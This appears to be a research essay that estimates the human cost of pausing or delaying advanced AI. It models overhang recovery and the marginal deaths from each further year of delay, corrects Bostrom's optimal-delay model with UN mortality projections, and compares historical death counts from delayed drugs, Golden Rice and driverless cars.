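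| What happens after the three-year pause | Extra deaths if cures spread overnight | Extra deaths if cures spread over twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is ever recovered | 93 million | 93 million |
| One year is recovered by the end, and no more | 62 million | 62 million |
| The other two years are recovered over a decade | 52 million | 13 million |
| The other two years are recovered at once | None | None |

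A ten-year recovery barely helps if cures spread overnight, because medicine has made up only four months of the gap by the time they arrive, 1.7 years late. If cures spread slowly, the same recovery prevents almost four-fifths of the deaths, because most of those deaths would have come later. The earlier example of a temporary shift gave a higher figure, 31 million, because medicine there stayed a full two years behind until the tenth year.

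If the pause ended ten years before the first cures were due, even the slow recovery would prevent all the extra deaths, because medicine would be back on schedule before any patient missed a cure. This conflicts with Bostrom's case for pausing late, since a late pause leaves the least time to catch up.

### Which inputs would a pause stop?

How much lost time developers can recover depends on what they were allowed to do during the delay. The next table uses the same shares, a third for chips and two-thirds for algorithms. It assumes that developers can use everything that built up during a three-year pause as soon as it ends, and that they recover no more time after that.

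| What the pause stops | Time recovered | Delay | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips, algorithms and large training runs | None | 3 years | 93 million |
| Algorithms and large training runs | 1 year | 2 years | 62 million |
| Large training runs and nine-tenths of the computing power for experiments | 1.7 years | 1.3 years | 40 million |
| New chips only | 2 years | 1 year | 31 million |
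| Large training runs only | Almost 3 years | A few months | Under 16 million |

The lower rows matter because algorithms seem to have driven most of the recent gains. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published the company's record of how well its models predict text after pre-training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan said that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress, which could continue during a pause that limited only the size of training runs.

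A limit on pre-training alone would stop even less. Kaplan notes that the measure does not cover the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital. Developers who could not pre-train a new model could still make such gains with an old one.

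Algorithms do need chips, however, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If a pause left researchers with a tenth of their computing power, software would improve at about 35% of its former pace. The 1.7 years in the table combines one year from chips and 0.7 from this slower research. The fourth row is too optimistic because a lack of new chips would also hold back experiments.

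Under the formula, recovery could also continue after the pause. A laboratory that returned to work with the same staff and 17.6 times as much computing power would improve its software 3.6 times as fast as when it stopped, because it would have far more chips and the remaining ideas would be no harder to find than before. If steady progress in the past depended on a growing supply of chips, the laboratory would now be moving faster than its original schedule, and the gap would keep shrinking.

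Small experiments may be a poor substitute for large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, a method multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. Researchers limited to small runs might discard such a method. If they kept it, they would get most of the benefit as soon as large runs resumed.

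A pause may also fail to stop all the work it forbids. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user backslashN worries that if frontier models need so little computing power, agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips will miss dangerous projects. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the computing figure covers most of the year's Claude models, so the most capable may have used more. Work that continues despite a pause makes the pause less safe, but it also shortens the delay in advanced AI.

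The speed limits Amodei proposes would work differently. He says "pacing" does not mean halting training or technical progress, so many inputs would keep improving. But he also attributes the recent acceleration mainly to AI's growing ability to build its successors. Limiting the use of that ability would slow progress in algorithms, so less of the lost time could be made up later.

### What chip limits are doing to Chinese developers

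New American rules on chips are a partial test of what happens when one input becomes scarce. Moonshot, a Chinese company, trains its models on rented computing power, much of it abroad. If it loses all overseas computing, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release brought as large an advance as before, two years without overseas computing would leave Moonshot at least a year behind its original schedule.

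Its rival Z.AI had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026, but the release could slip into the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). Chips may not be the only reason. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) also cites new barriers to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a rival's model.

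These reports suggest that chip limits slow developers, even when algorithms matter more. They provide little evidence about recovery, because the restrictions are still in force and Moonshot's figure is only a forecast. A single company can also catch up more easily than the world can. If the limits ended, Moonshot could learn from rivals that had moved ahead, which no developer could do after a worldwide pause.

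### Have other technologies caught up after an interruption?

If overhangs are common, a technology that stalls should later improve unusually fast until it returns to its old trend. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for this pattern in records of past technologies and found no clear example.

That should make us less confident that AI would quickly return to its original path. But a good test requires a technology that stops while its inputs keep improving, and such cases are rare. A war or recession that interrupts a technology usually holds back its suppliers too, whereas a legal pause on training AI might leave chip factories running at full speed.

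In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), the economists Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger studied how science was affected when the First World War, and a boycott of German and Austrian scientists after it, cut researchers off from work in enemy countries. They compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from their own country. Both groups lived through the war, so comparing them helps separate the effect of losing foreign knowledge from the war's other effects.

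After 1914, the scientists who had relied on foreign work published fewer papers in top journals, produced less research that led to Nobel Prize nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The decline was twice as large for those who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%. Interrupting some research can therefore also reduce discoveries in permitted research that builds on it. The study doesn't show whether technology as a whole ended up permanently behind, since others may have made the same discoveries later.

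Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares German and Austrian university departments that lost scientists to Nazi dismissals with departments that lost buildings to Allied bombing. Losing a tenth of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output stayed lower in the long run. Losing a tenth of its buildings reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered. If AI research is similar, the time lost to a pause will be easier to make up when researchers stay together, even if their equipment goes out of date.

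### Why a pause could cost more than its own length

A three-year pause could delay AI by more than three years if developers had to rebuild what they had lost during it. Researchers might take other jobs and forget how to make a large training run work, or never write it down. American engineers had this problem in the 2000s, when they needed more of a secret material for nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank. They had kept few records of how to make it, and most of the people who knew had left. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the trouble making Fogbank had helped delay the refurbishment of a warhead by about a year.

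An AI company would probably lose less. It would still have its code and trained models, and during most pauses its staff could keep running existing products or working on safety. It could lose more if a pause banned all research or lasted long enough for people to build careers elsewhere.

A pause could also delay medicine more than it delays AI. Bostrom warns that a pause might cause a recession and general pessimism. Laboratories and hospitals might then have less money.

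The largest risk is that a temporary pause becomes permanent. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany shut down its oldest nuclear reactors for what was meant to be three months and never restarted them. Other pauses have ended more or less as planned. For example, biologists stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them under safety rules within about two years.

Bostrom describes two ways people could keep extending a pause without ever deciding to make it permanent. The first is that people weigh immediate costs far more heavily than distant ones. A swimmer who means to get into cold water may keep putting it off for another minute, and a government may likewise postpone the launch each time the date arrives. The second can happen even if people's preferences are consistent over time. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may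 gain from waiting a few decades, and by then a new group will be in charge with the same reason to wait.

An overhang could make this worse, because people may be more afraid to end a pause if they expect a larger jump when it ends. But Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement unless one dominant developer or an international body controlled the timing. A leading company that pauses alone has little reason to stay paused once a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, and a tightly enforced worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere.

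Even a small chance of this greatly increases the expected delay. Suppose a three-year pause normally leaves AI two years late because of the overhang, but there is a 10% chance that the pause turns into a 30-year delay. The expected delay is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8 years. Under the one-to-one shift, that means 149 million expected deaths, or somewhat fewer if other research found some of the cures within 30 years. A chance of about 4% would cancel out the year that the overhang recovered.

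## Does each further year of delay cost fewer lives?

A government that has paused AI for four years and is considering a fifth needs to know the marginal cost of delay, which is the number of extra deaths caused by lengthening the delay by one year. This can be very different from the average cost, which is the total number of deaths divided by the length of the delay. For example, suppose trial sites are so scarce that AI could arrive three years later without delaying any cure, and that each further year of delay causes 31 million deaths. A five-year delay then averages 12.4 million deaths a year, but ending it a year early would save 31 million people.

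Under the one-to-one shift, each further year of delay adds the deaths that advanced AI could have averted in that year. That number starts at 31 million. Population ageing raises it, and medical progress without advanced AI lowers it. On plausible assumptions, these two trends roughly cancel out for about thirty years, so each further year of delay adds about as many deaths as the one before.

### More people will die each year

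The UN expects annual deaths to rise from 63.6 million in 2026 to 91.9 million in 2050 and 122.9 million in 2100, according to Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2026), which reproduces figures from the 2024 edition of World Population Prospects. Population growth explains only part of this rise, since the same figures imply that the world's population will grow by 16% between 2026 and 2050 and annual deaths by 44%.

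The rest of the increase comes from population ageing. Deaths per thousand people fell for decades and are now at about their lowest level. The UN projects that they will rise from 7.7 in 2026 to 9.5 in 2050, even though it expects the risk of dying at any given age to fall. The US Census Bureau's *Global Older Adult Population Projected to Nearly Double by 2060* (2026) projects that the number of people aged 65 or over will almost double by 2060. The UN expects more than half of all deaths to occur at age 80 or above by the late 2050s, compared with 17% in 1995.

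A delay of a given length therefore affects more people if it comes later. The UN figures add up to 696 million deaths from 2027 to 2036, 818 million from 2037 to 2046 and 935 million from 2047 to 2056. Barnett estimates that nearly a billion people would die during a decade of delay. That is close to the total for the last of these decades, but the delay would account for that many deaths only if AI could have prevented almost all of them.

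Some figures used in online arguments about AI are also too high. They put deaths among people alive today at about 2 billion within 20 years and 4 billion within 30. The UN projects 1.5 billion and 2.4 billion deaths over those periods, even counting the deaths of people not yet born.

### What background progress does to the marginal cost

The UN projections already allow for better medicine. World life expectancy was 73.3 years in 2024, according to InDepthNews' *UN projects world population to rise from 8.2 to 10.3 billion*, and the UN expects it to reach about 77.4 by 2054. An adult's risk of dying roughly doubles with every eight years of age, so a gain of about four years over three decades implies that death rates at each age fall by about 1% a year. Reducing the UN's death totals to account for future medical progress would therefore count that progress twice.

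Background progress can still change the share of deaths that AI could prevent. There are two simple possibilities:

- **Different cures.** Human researchers find treatments that AI's discoveries would add to. AI would then halve death rates whenever it came, and the avertable share would stay at 50%.
- **The same cures.** Human researchers gradually find what AI would have found. AI would then bring death rates down to half of today's level, however late it came, and would have less left to do each year.

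If researchers find the same cures, and death rates at each age fall by 1% a year, then after *t* years

avertable share = 1 − 0.5 / 0.99^t

Here 0.99^t is the death rate after t years without AI, as a fraction of today's rate, and 0.5 is the rate with AI. The share falls to 45% after ten years, 39% after twenty and 25% after forty. It reaches zero after 69 years, when human researchers have halved death rates on their own and further delay causes no additional deaths.

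For a single disease, the marginal cost drops to zero as soon as doctors have an equally good cure without AI.

### Counting only people alive today

If only people already alive count, as in Bostrom's analysis, the number of deaths added by each further year of delay must eventually fall, because that group shrinks every year.

To count deaths among people alive when the delay begins, we can subtract the deaths of people born during the delay from the UN total. The UN expects about 133 million births in 2027. Roughly 3% of newborns die in their first year, 4% by the age of ten, 5% by twenty and 8% by forty. If we apply these shares to each year's births, and lower the shares by 1% a year to allow for progress, we get about 3 million deaths among newborns in the first year of the delay. Over forty years, about 220 million people born during the delay would die, out of a total of 3.5 billion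 deaths.

Leaving out the deaths of people not yet born makes little difference, because nearly everyone who dies in the next few decades is already alive. As the people alive today age, their annual deaths would rise from about 62 million in the first year of a delay to about 100 million in the fortieth, even though far fewer of them would be left by then. Their annual deaths probably won't start to fall until the 2070s at the earliest.

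### Delays from one year to forty

The table gives total extra deaths under the one-to-one shift, assuming AI-enabled medicine would otherwise have been in full use from the start of 2027. To get each total, we multiply the UN's projected deaths in each year of the delay by that year's avertable share and add the results.

| Length of delay | Everyone, different cures | People alive today, different cures | Everyone, same cures | People alive today, same cures |
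|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 32 million | 31 million | 32 million | 30 million |
| 5 years | 167 million | 157 million | 162 million | 152 million |
| 10 years | 348 million | 326 million | 328 million | 307 million |
| 20 years | 757 million | 711 million | 667 million | 626 million |
| 40 years | 1,741 million | 1,631 million | 1,291 million | 1,210 million |

For delays of up to ten years, the four estimates differ by at most 13%. The usual figure of 31 million deaths a year gives 310 million for a ten-year delay, which is close to all four. The estimates differ much more for a forty-year delay, mostly because they depend on different assumptions about how much human researchers achieve.

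The next table compares the marginal cost with the average, counting everyone.

| Length of delay | Deaths from the last year, different cures | Average per year, different cures | Deaths from the last year, same cures | Average per year, same cures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 32 million | 32 million | 32 million | 32 million |
| 5 years | 34 million | 33 million | 33 million | 32 million |
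| 10 years | 37 million | 35 million | 34 million | 33 million |
| 20 years | 44 million | 38 million | 34 million | 33 million |
| 40 years | 54 million | 44 million | 27 million | 32 million |

If researchers find different cures, each further year of delay adds more deaths than the one before. If they find the same cures, the number added each year rises very slightly until the seventeenth year, then declines, and doesn't fall below its starting level until the thirtieth. The average per year is the same for a forty-year delay as for a one-year delay, even though the fortieth year adds 5 million fewer deaths than the first.

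The second pair of columns depends heavily on the pace of background progress. If death rates at each age kept falling at their average pace since 1950, about 1.5% a year, and researchers found the same cures, the number of deaths added by each further year of delay would fall from the start, to roughly 30 million in the tenth year, 26 million in the twentieth and 7 million in the fortieth. If death rates fell by less than about 1.3% a year, ageing would at first outweigh this progress, and the number of added deaths would rise.

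A more realistic starting date also raises the totals. If AI-enabled medicine would have been in full use from 2037 without the delay, a ten-year delay would cause 409 million deaths with different cures and 339 million with the same cures, compared with 348 million and 328 million in the table.

All these totals assume that the people AI saves would survive at least until the delay ends. This is reasonable for a short delay, or for treatments that make people biologically young. It is doubtful for a forty-year delay if AI only halves the risk of death at each age, which would give an 80-year-old about the same risk as a 72-year-old. In that case, many of the people saved in the first decade would die of something else before the fourth. Long delays would still shorten a great many lives, but the final difference in the number of deaths would be smaller than the table shows.

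### Is another year worth it?

A government can use the number of deaths from another year of delay to work out how much safer AI has to become during that year to justify waiting. For the first year, the risk of extinction still has to fall by about 0.4 percentage points to break even.

Suppose the risk starts at 20%, and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year. The first year lowers the risk by two percentage points, five times what is needed to justify the delay. The fifteenth lowers it by 0.46 points and the sixteenth by 0.41. If researchers find different cures, each extra year of delay around then leads to the deaths of about 0.44% of the population, so waiting is worthwhile for 15 years. If they find the same cures, it is worthwhile for 17. Waiting stops being worthwhile mainly because each year of safety work reduces the risk by less than the one before, while the number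 of deaths from each year of delay hardly changes.

Delaying AI also causes losses other than deaths. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and work on more capable systems. In one policy, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops AI along the path it would otherwise have followed. If safety research is as productive as in Gan's main scenario, the version with the smallest loss to customers takes 7.5 months, and they lose 4.1% of the value of five years of service.

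Gan lists this loss separately from the risk of catastrophe and doesn't convert one into the other. The measure also misses most medical benefits, because it doesn't count cures that reach patients after the five years. Under the one-to-one shift, a 7.5-month delay would cause about 20 million deaths on top of the lost services.

### Bostrom's constant risk of death

Bostrom's timing model gives very different numbers of deaths for each further year of delay, because it assumes a constant 1/40 yearly risk of death, which puts many of the deaths too early. In the model, about 2.5% of people alive today, or 205 million, would die in the first year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only about 0.76% of the population a year. The model therefore overstates the deaths from a short delay by a factor of more than three.

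| Length of delay | People alive today who die, at Bostrom's constant risk | People alive today who die, from UN projections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| 5 years | 12% | 4% |
| 10 years | 22% | 8% |
| 20 years | 39% | 17% |
| 40 years | 63% | 39% |

The model also gets the trend wrong. A person's risk of death rises with age, and annual deaths among people alive today will rise for decades. The model applies a constant risk to a shrinking group, so its annual deaths fall from the start, from 205 million in the first year to 77 million in the fortieth. A constant risk would also leave 8% of today's population alive in a hundred years, even without advanced AI.

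A 2.5% yearly risk of death is roughly a 70-year-old's, which partly supports DaystarEld's complaint that the paper suits people over 60 better than humanity as a whole.

### How much does this change the best delay?

We can test this by putting more realistic death rates into Bostrom's model. His formula for the best launch date amounts to a rule: launch once the risk of catastrophe has fallen to

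(m − m₁) / (m + r)

where *m* is the current yearly risk of death, m₁ is the risk after a successful launch (1/1400) and *r* is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the danger. The same rule works when *m* changes from year to year.

In the UN-based figures, *m* for people alive today starts at about 0.73% and rises by about 2.5% of its value each year, reaching 1.9% after forty years. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, people should launch immediately if the initial risk is below 6%. With Bostrom's constant death rate, the limit is 19%. The next table gives the best delay for higher risks and faster safety work. The "constant" columns are Bostrom's results, and the "rising" columns use the UN-based death rates.

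| Initial risk from AI | A tenth of the risk removed each year, constant | A tenth removed, rising | Half of the risk removed each year, constant | Half removed, rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 2.3 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 2.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 16.5 years | 3.9 years | 5.5 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 20.1 years | 4.6 years | 6.2 years |

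The correction lengthens every delay in the table except the one that stays at zero. It has the largest effect when safety work is slow and the initial risk is moderate. At a 20% initial risk, the delay grows from eight months to more than nine years. Bostrom describes the best delays as modest, typically a single-digit number of years. The corrected delays still fit that description if safety work halves the risk each year, but not if it removes only a tenth of the risk each year and the initial risk is high.

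Slower safety work can reverse the advice altogether. If it removes only 1% of the risk each year and the initial risk is 50%, Bostrom's model favours launching immediately. With the UN-based death rates, the best delay is 10.6 years. (One of Bostrom's published results for this rate of progress also seems to be a misprint. A commenter on Bostrom's paper rebuilt the table and found that the best delay for a 95% initial risk should be 31.4 years instead of 14.3.)

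The correction matters less in Bostrom's fuller models. In one of them, people discount the future at 3% a year and expect life after AGI to be twice as good as life now, so they have a reason to hurry even if nobody dies while they wait. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, the rising death rate lengthens the best delay from zero to 2.3 years when the initial risk is 20%, and from 6.7 to 10.4 years when it is 50%. Both changes are substantial, but much smaller than the jump from eight months to nine years.

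Another commenter raised a different problem with counting only people alive today. If the model's best delay is three years, a government that runs it again a year later, for everyone alive by then, might get three years again, and so on forever. This won't happen as long as safety work continues, because a year of safety work lowers the risk from AI and brings the government closer to the point where it should launch.

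Updating the group to count everyone then alive postpones the launch somewhat. New births keep the average risk of death lower than in a group that only gets older, so people have less reason to hurry. With a 50% initial risk and a tenth of it removed each year, a government that updated the group would launch after 18.3 years instead of 16.5.

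## How have deaths from other delayed technologies been counted?

Nobody can yet check a count of deaths from delaying advanced AI against what happened. But economists and doctors have made similar counts for medicines, a genetically modified crop and driverless cars, and critics have had years to examine them. Many of the disagreements are about when the technology would have been ready, or how widely people would have used it, without the delay.

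### New drugs in the United States

Congress tightened the rules for new drugs in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Companies already had to show the FDA that a drug was safe, and now they also had to prove that it worked. Congress removed the requirement that the FDA decide within 180 days.

Companies introduced about 41 drugs a year with new active ingredients between 1951 and 1962, and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) asked whether patients had gained or lost from the 1962 law. He used the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available to estimate how many new drugs would have appeared without it. His model fitted the years before 1962 well and predicted about 41 new drugs a year afterward, so he attributed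 the whole shortfall of 25 a year to the law.

Peltzman measured the loss in money, as the difference between what the missing drugs would have been worth to buyers and what they would have cost. He then subtracted what the law saved by keeping useless drugs off the market. This saving was small because, even before 1962, doctors and patients had hardly ever given up on a new drug after four years' experience with it. The net loss was between $330 million and $400 million a year, comparable to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions. He left drug safety to a longer study and did not estimate deaths in this one.

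The result depends heavily on how many new drugs would have been introduced without the law. The annual number had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. In Peltzman's model, conditions in the drug market caused that drop, and the number would have recovered without the law. If it had instead stayed at 27, the law would have prevented about 11 new drugs a year, fewer than half as many as the model implies.

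Gieringer (1985) raised other objections in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, although he too thought the FDA did more harm than good. New drugs also became rarer in other countries, and companies may have grown more cautious on their own after thalidomide. Sales are also a poor measure of health benefits, since worthless patent medicines once sold very well.

Peltzman compared the United States with Britain, whose rules were looser. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. To maintain its earlier ratio to Britain, it would have needed about 2.2 times as many new drugs as it got in the later period, whereas his model implies 2.9 times. Peltzman thought the British comparison understated the harm, because the American law could have reduced the number of new drugs in Britain too. Firms that sold drugs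 in both countries might abandon a drug altogether if American approval cost too much.

### The drug lag

The pharmacologist William Wardell studied the "drug lag", or how much later drugs reached American patients than patients abroad. In *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973), he found that nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States between 1962 and 1971. The FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, conceded that a lag existed, according to Time's *The Drug Lag*. In *More Regulation or Better Therapies* (1979), Wardell reported that the United States was the 51st country to approve the tuberculosis drug rifampin and the 106th to approve the antibacterial drug co-trimoxazole.

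Delaying a drug causes deaths only if the drug would have saved lives. Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors used it optimally in heart attack patients. Doctors seldom use a new drug optimally, so the likely number was lower. Practolol had serious side effects, and *Testing times*, a history of the case, describes it as the first British drug disaster after thalidomide. Wardell knew that the drug was toxic but thought the danger was small and controllable for patients at such high risk of death.

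Gieringer tried to count deaths from approval delays in general. He assumed a one-to-one shift, in which delaying a drug that saves 1,000 lives a year by one year leads to 1,000 deaths. With help from medical experts, he estimated that new drugs had lowered the American death rate by 50 to 102 per 100,000 people between 1950 and 1977, or about 19 to 38 per decade. In a population of roughly 200 million, delaying each decade's improvement by a year would lead to 37,000 to 76,000 deaths. This is the earlier formula N × (a − b), with N equal to one year. Gieringer's estimates ranged from 21,000 to 120,000 lives lost per decade, depending on whether approval took 8 or 19 months and whether he included tuberculosis drugs.

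These totals treat the whole approval time as avoidable. That fits Gieringer's proposal to let patients buy unapproved drugs with a warning, but not a proposal to make the FDA as fast as regulators abroad, which also took time to approve drugs. Drugs approved before 1962, when delays were fairly short, account for most of the lives in his calculation.

Gieringer warned that the one-to-one assumption might be wrong. Doctors made little use of drugs for high blood pressure until a public education campaign more than a decade after the first of them went on sale. Only about 12% of people with the condition had it under control in the early 1960s, compared with 45% or more after the campaign. If the drugs had arrived a year later and the campaign had happened on the same date, few patients would have missed treatment, so the drugs had years of slack in the sense used earlier.

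Counts for single drugs can also overlap. Gieringer estimated that a seven-year delay in using drugs such as timolol to prevent second heart attacks had caused 45,000 to 70,000 deaths. Timolol and practolol are both beta blockers, and many of these patients are the same people Wardell hoped to save with practolol. Adding the two estimates would count their deaths twice.

### Faster approval and Vioxx

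In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for meeting review deadlines. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) compared the value of having drugs earlier, which they estimated from sales figures, with the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. They estimated that faster reviews saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years and that at most about 56,000 were lost.

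The "equivalent" life-years are converted from money. Philipson and colleagues put the total economic gain at $14 billion to $31 billion, and their life-year figures match that gain divided by $100,000 per life-year. The total includes $7 billion to $11 billion for drug companies. Counting only the $7 billion to $20 billion that went to consumers would give 70,000 to 200,000 life-years, but that figure would also be converted from money, since nobody had observed patients living longer.

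The estimate of harm was meant to be far too high. It assumed that faster review had caused every withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs had helped no one. But it relied on reports of side effects sent to the FDA, and most side effects are never reported. For the arthritis painkiller Vioxx, on sale from 1999 to 2004, these reports included 1,349 deaths.

A study of patients in California suggested a much larger toll. In *The Lancet* in 2005, David Graham and colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44% of these people died, and each lost the 16.2 years that Philipson and colleagues assumed, the loss from Vioxx alone was 630,000 to one million life-years, more than Philipson and colleagues' highest estimate of the gains. Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, objected that the estimate of these deaths came from a mathematical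 model with many assumptions.

Even if Graham's estimate is right, how much of the harm was due to faster review depends on what a slower FDA would have done:

| What slower review would have done | Life-years lost because of faster review |
|---|---|
| Kept Vioxx off the market | 630,000 to 1 million |
| Approved it a year later, with withdrawal still in 2004 | Roughly 125,000 to 200,000 |
| Approved it a year later, with withdrawal also a year later | None |

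The middle row assumes that patients used the drug at a steady rate for about five years. In the bottom row, the same harm happens a year later. Delay can postpone a technology's harms as well as its benefits, so a net count needs a counterfactual for each.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is a genetically modified crop that produces beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A can blind children and makes them more likely to die of infections. The developers had a prototype in 1999, but as of 2012 no country had approved it.

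Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated how many healthy life-years India lost by not introducing Golden Rice in 2002. They took the crop's benefits from the pessimistic scenario in an earlier study, which implies that it would eventually save about 204,000 healthy life-years a year, out of the 2.3 million that India was losing to vitamin A deficiency. They then compared the benefits of introducing it in 2002 with those of introducing it in 2012. The difference was 1.4 million life-years with future years discounted at 3%, or 2.04 million without discounting.

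The undiscounted figure is ten years multiplied by 204,000, so this too is a one-to-one shift. Some of the 1.4 million life-years that Wesseler and Zilberman describe as lost "over the past decade" must be lost after 2012, because farmers in their model adopt the seeds gradually. The same is true of cures that spread slowly.

Life-years are also easy to mistake for lives. A summary by the Genetic Literacy Project (2014) gives the toll as 1.4 million lives in its web address, but correctly as life-years in its text. In the data that Wesseler and Zilberman used, vitamin A deficiency killed about 71,600 Indian children a year, or one for every 32 life-years lost to death, blindness and illness together. If Golden Rice reduced all three in the same proportion, a ten-year delay would lead to about 64,000 deaths, which is less than a twentieth of 1.4 million.

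They mainly asked how much harm a government would have to expect from the crop for waiting to make sense. They valued a life-year at $500, which made Golden Rice worth $2.76 billion to India after costs. They assumed that the government's fears had a 50% chance of proving unfounded and that finding out would take ten years on average. Waiting would then preserve only about 39% of the crop's value, because there is a 50% chance that the crop is never introduced, and its benefits come late if it is. The government should therefore wait only if it expects immediate introduction to do at least $1.7 billion of harm, which is the other 61% of the crop's value.

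Wesseler and Zilberman treat this sum as a measure of the opposition's power. But they infer that power from the delay, so the sum is a poor measure of it if the crop was late for some other reason.

*Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems*, published in Scientific American, assumed that Golden Rice had been ready apart from regulatory approval. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the journalist Tom Philpott objected that the developers still had no variety fit for farmers. In *Golden Rice* (2016), the economists Wesseler and Zilberman replied that they had taken the 2002 date from the expectations of experienced rice breeders and genetic engineers, and that regulation had caused some of the technical delay. Regulators approve each insertion of the new genes separately, so developers had to choose one and breed it into local varieties, even though testing several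 at once would have been quicker.

Later evidence partly supports both sides. In 2017 the Indian researcher Haritha Bollinedi and colleagues reported breeding one version of Golden Rice into Swarna, a popular Indian variety. The plants were stunted and yielded poorly because the inserted DNA had disrupted one of the rice's own genes. Approval would not have made that version useful to farmers. But if developers had been allowed to test many versions in the field, they might have found the problem sooner and switched to another version.

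If a good variety would have been ready in 2008 without any opposition or special regulation, the delay up to 2012 would be four years instead of ten, and would account for about 820,000 lost life-years, or 25,000 deaths. If breeders would have needed until 2012 anyway, the opposition caused no deaths in that time. Wesseler and Zilberman had good evidence of what experts expected around 2000, but experts are often too optimistic about their own projects.

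Philpott also pointed out that there are other ways to prevent vitamin A deficiency. Wesseler and Zilberman agree that Golden Rice would be unnecessary if affordable alternatives existed everywhere, and that the Philippines had reduced the deficiency by other means. But the deficiency persisted in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, so they chose India.

### Driverless cars

Deaths from a delay can also be estimated in advance. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked whether the United States should allow automated cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, or wait until they were 75% or 90% safer. Nobody knew how fast the cars would improve or how quickly people would adopt them, so Kalra and Groves ran their model under hundreds of assumptions.

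Early introduction saved more lives over the long run in every case tested, and in nearly every case over the first years. The long-run difference was often more than half a million lives.

A simplified example shows how cars only slightly safer than people could save so many lives. Suppose 40,000 people a year die on American roads, and automated cars, once on sale, take over another 2% of all driving each year. The cars are 10% safer than human drivers for the first ten years and 90% safer after that, whether or not anyone has been allowed to buy one.

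Selling automated cars ten years earlier saves only 4,400 lives in the first ten years. After that, the cars do 20% more of the country's driving than they would have with the later start, which saves 7,200 lives a year. The total after thirty years is about 148,000 lives, 97% of them saved after the first ten years.

The advantage of starting early therefore depends on whether cars introduced later can catch up in adoption. If people trusted the safer cars and adopted them twice as fast until they caught up, starting early would save only about 37,000 lives. Kalra and Groves also assume that cars improve through experience on the road, which is a further reason to start early. But bad accidents could turn the public against the technology. In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors,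 which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis a little over a year later.

Events have not followed the RAND scenarios closely. No car on sale in 2020 could drive itself everywhere 10% more safely than a person. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, started in a few cities with cars that seem to be much more than 10% safer than human drivers. In 2025, Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano published results for 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver through January of that year. The cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than expected for human drivers in the same areas.

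Waymo may have reached this level partly by limiting where its cars could go and by testing them with safety drivers first. If so, developers can gain much of the experience they need without selling a barely safer car to everyone, and the choice between 10% and 90% is less stark than in the model. But Waymo's results are weak evidence about its competitors.

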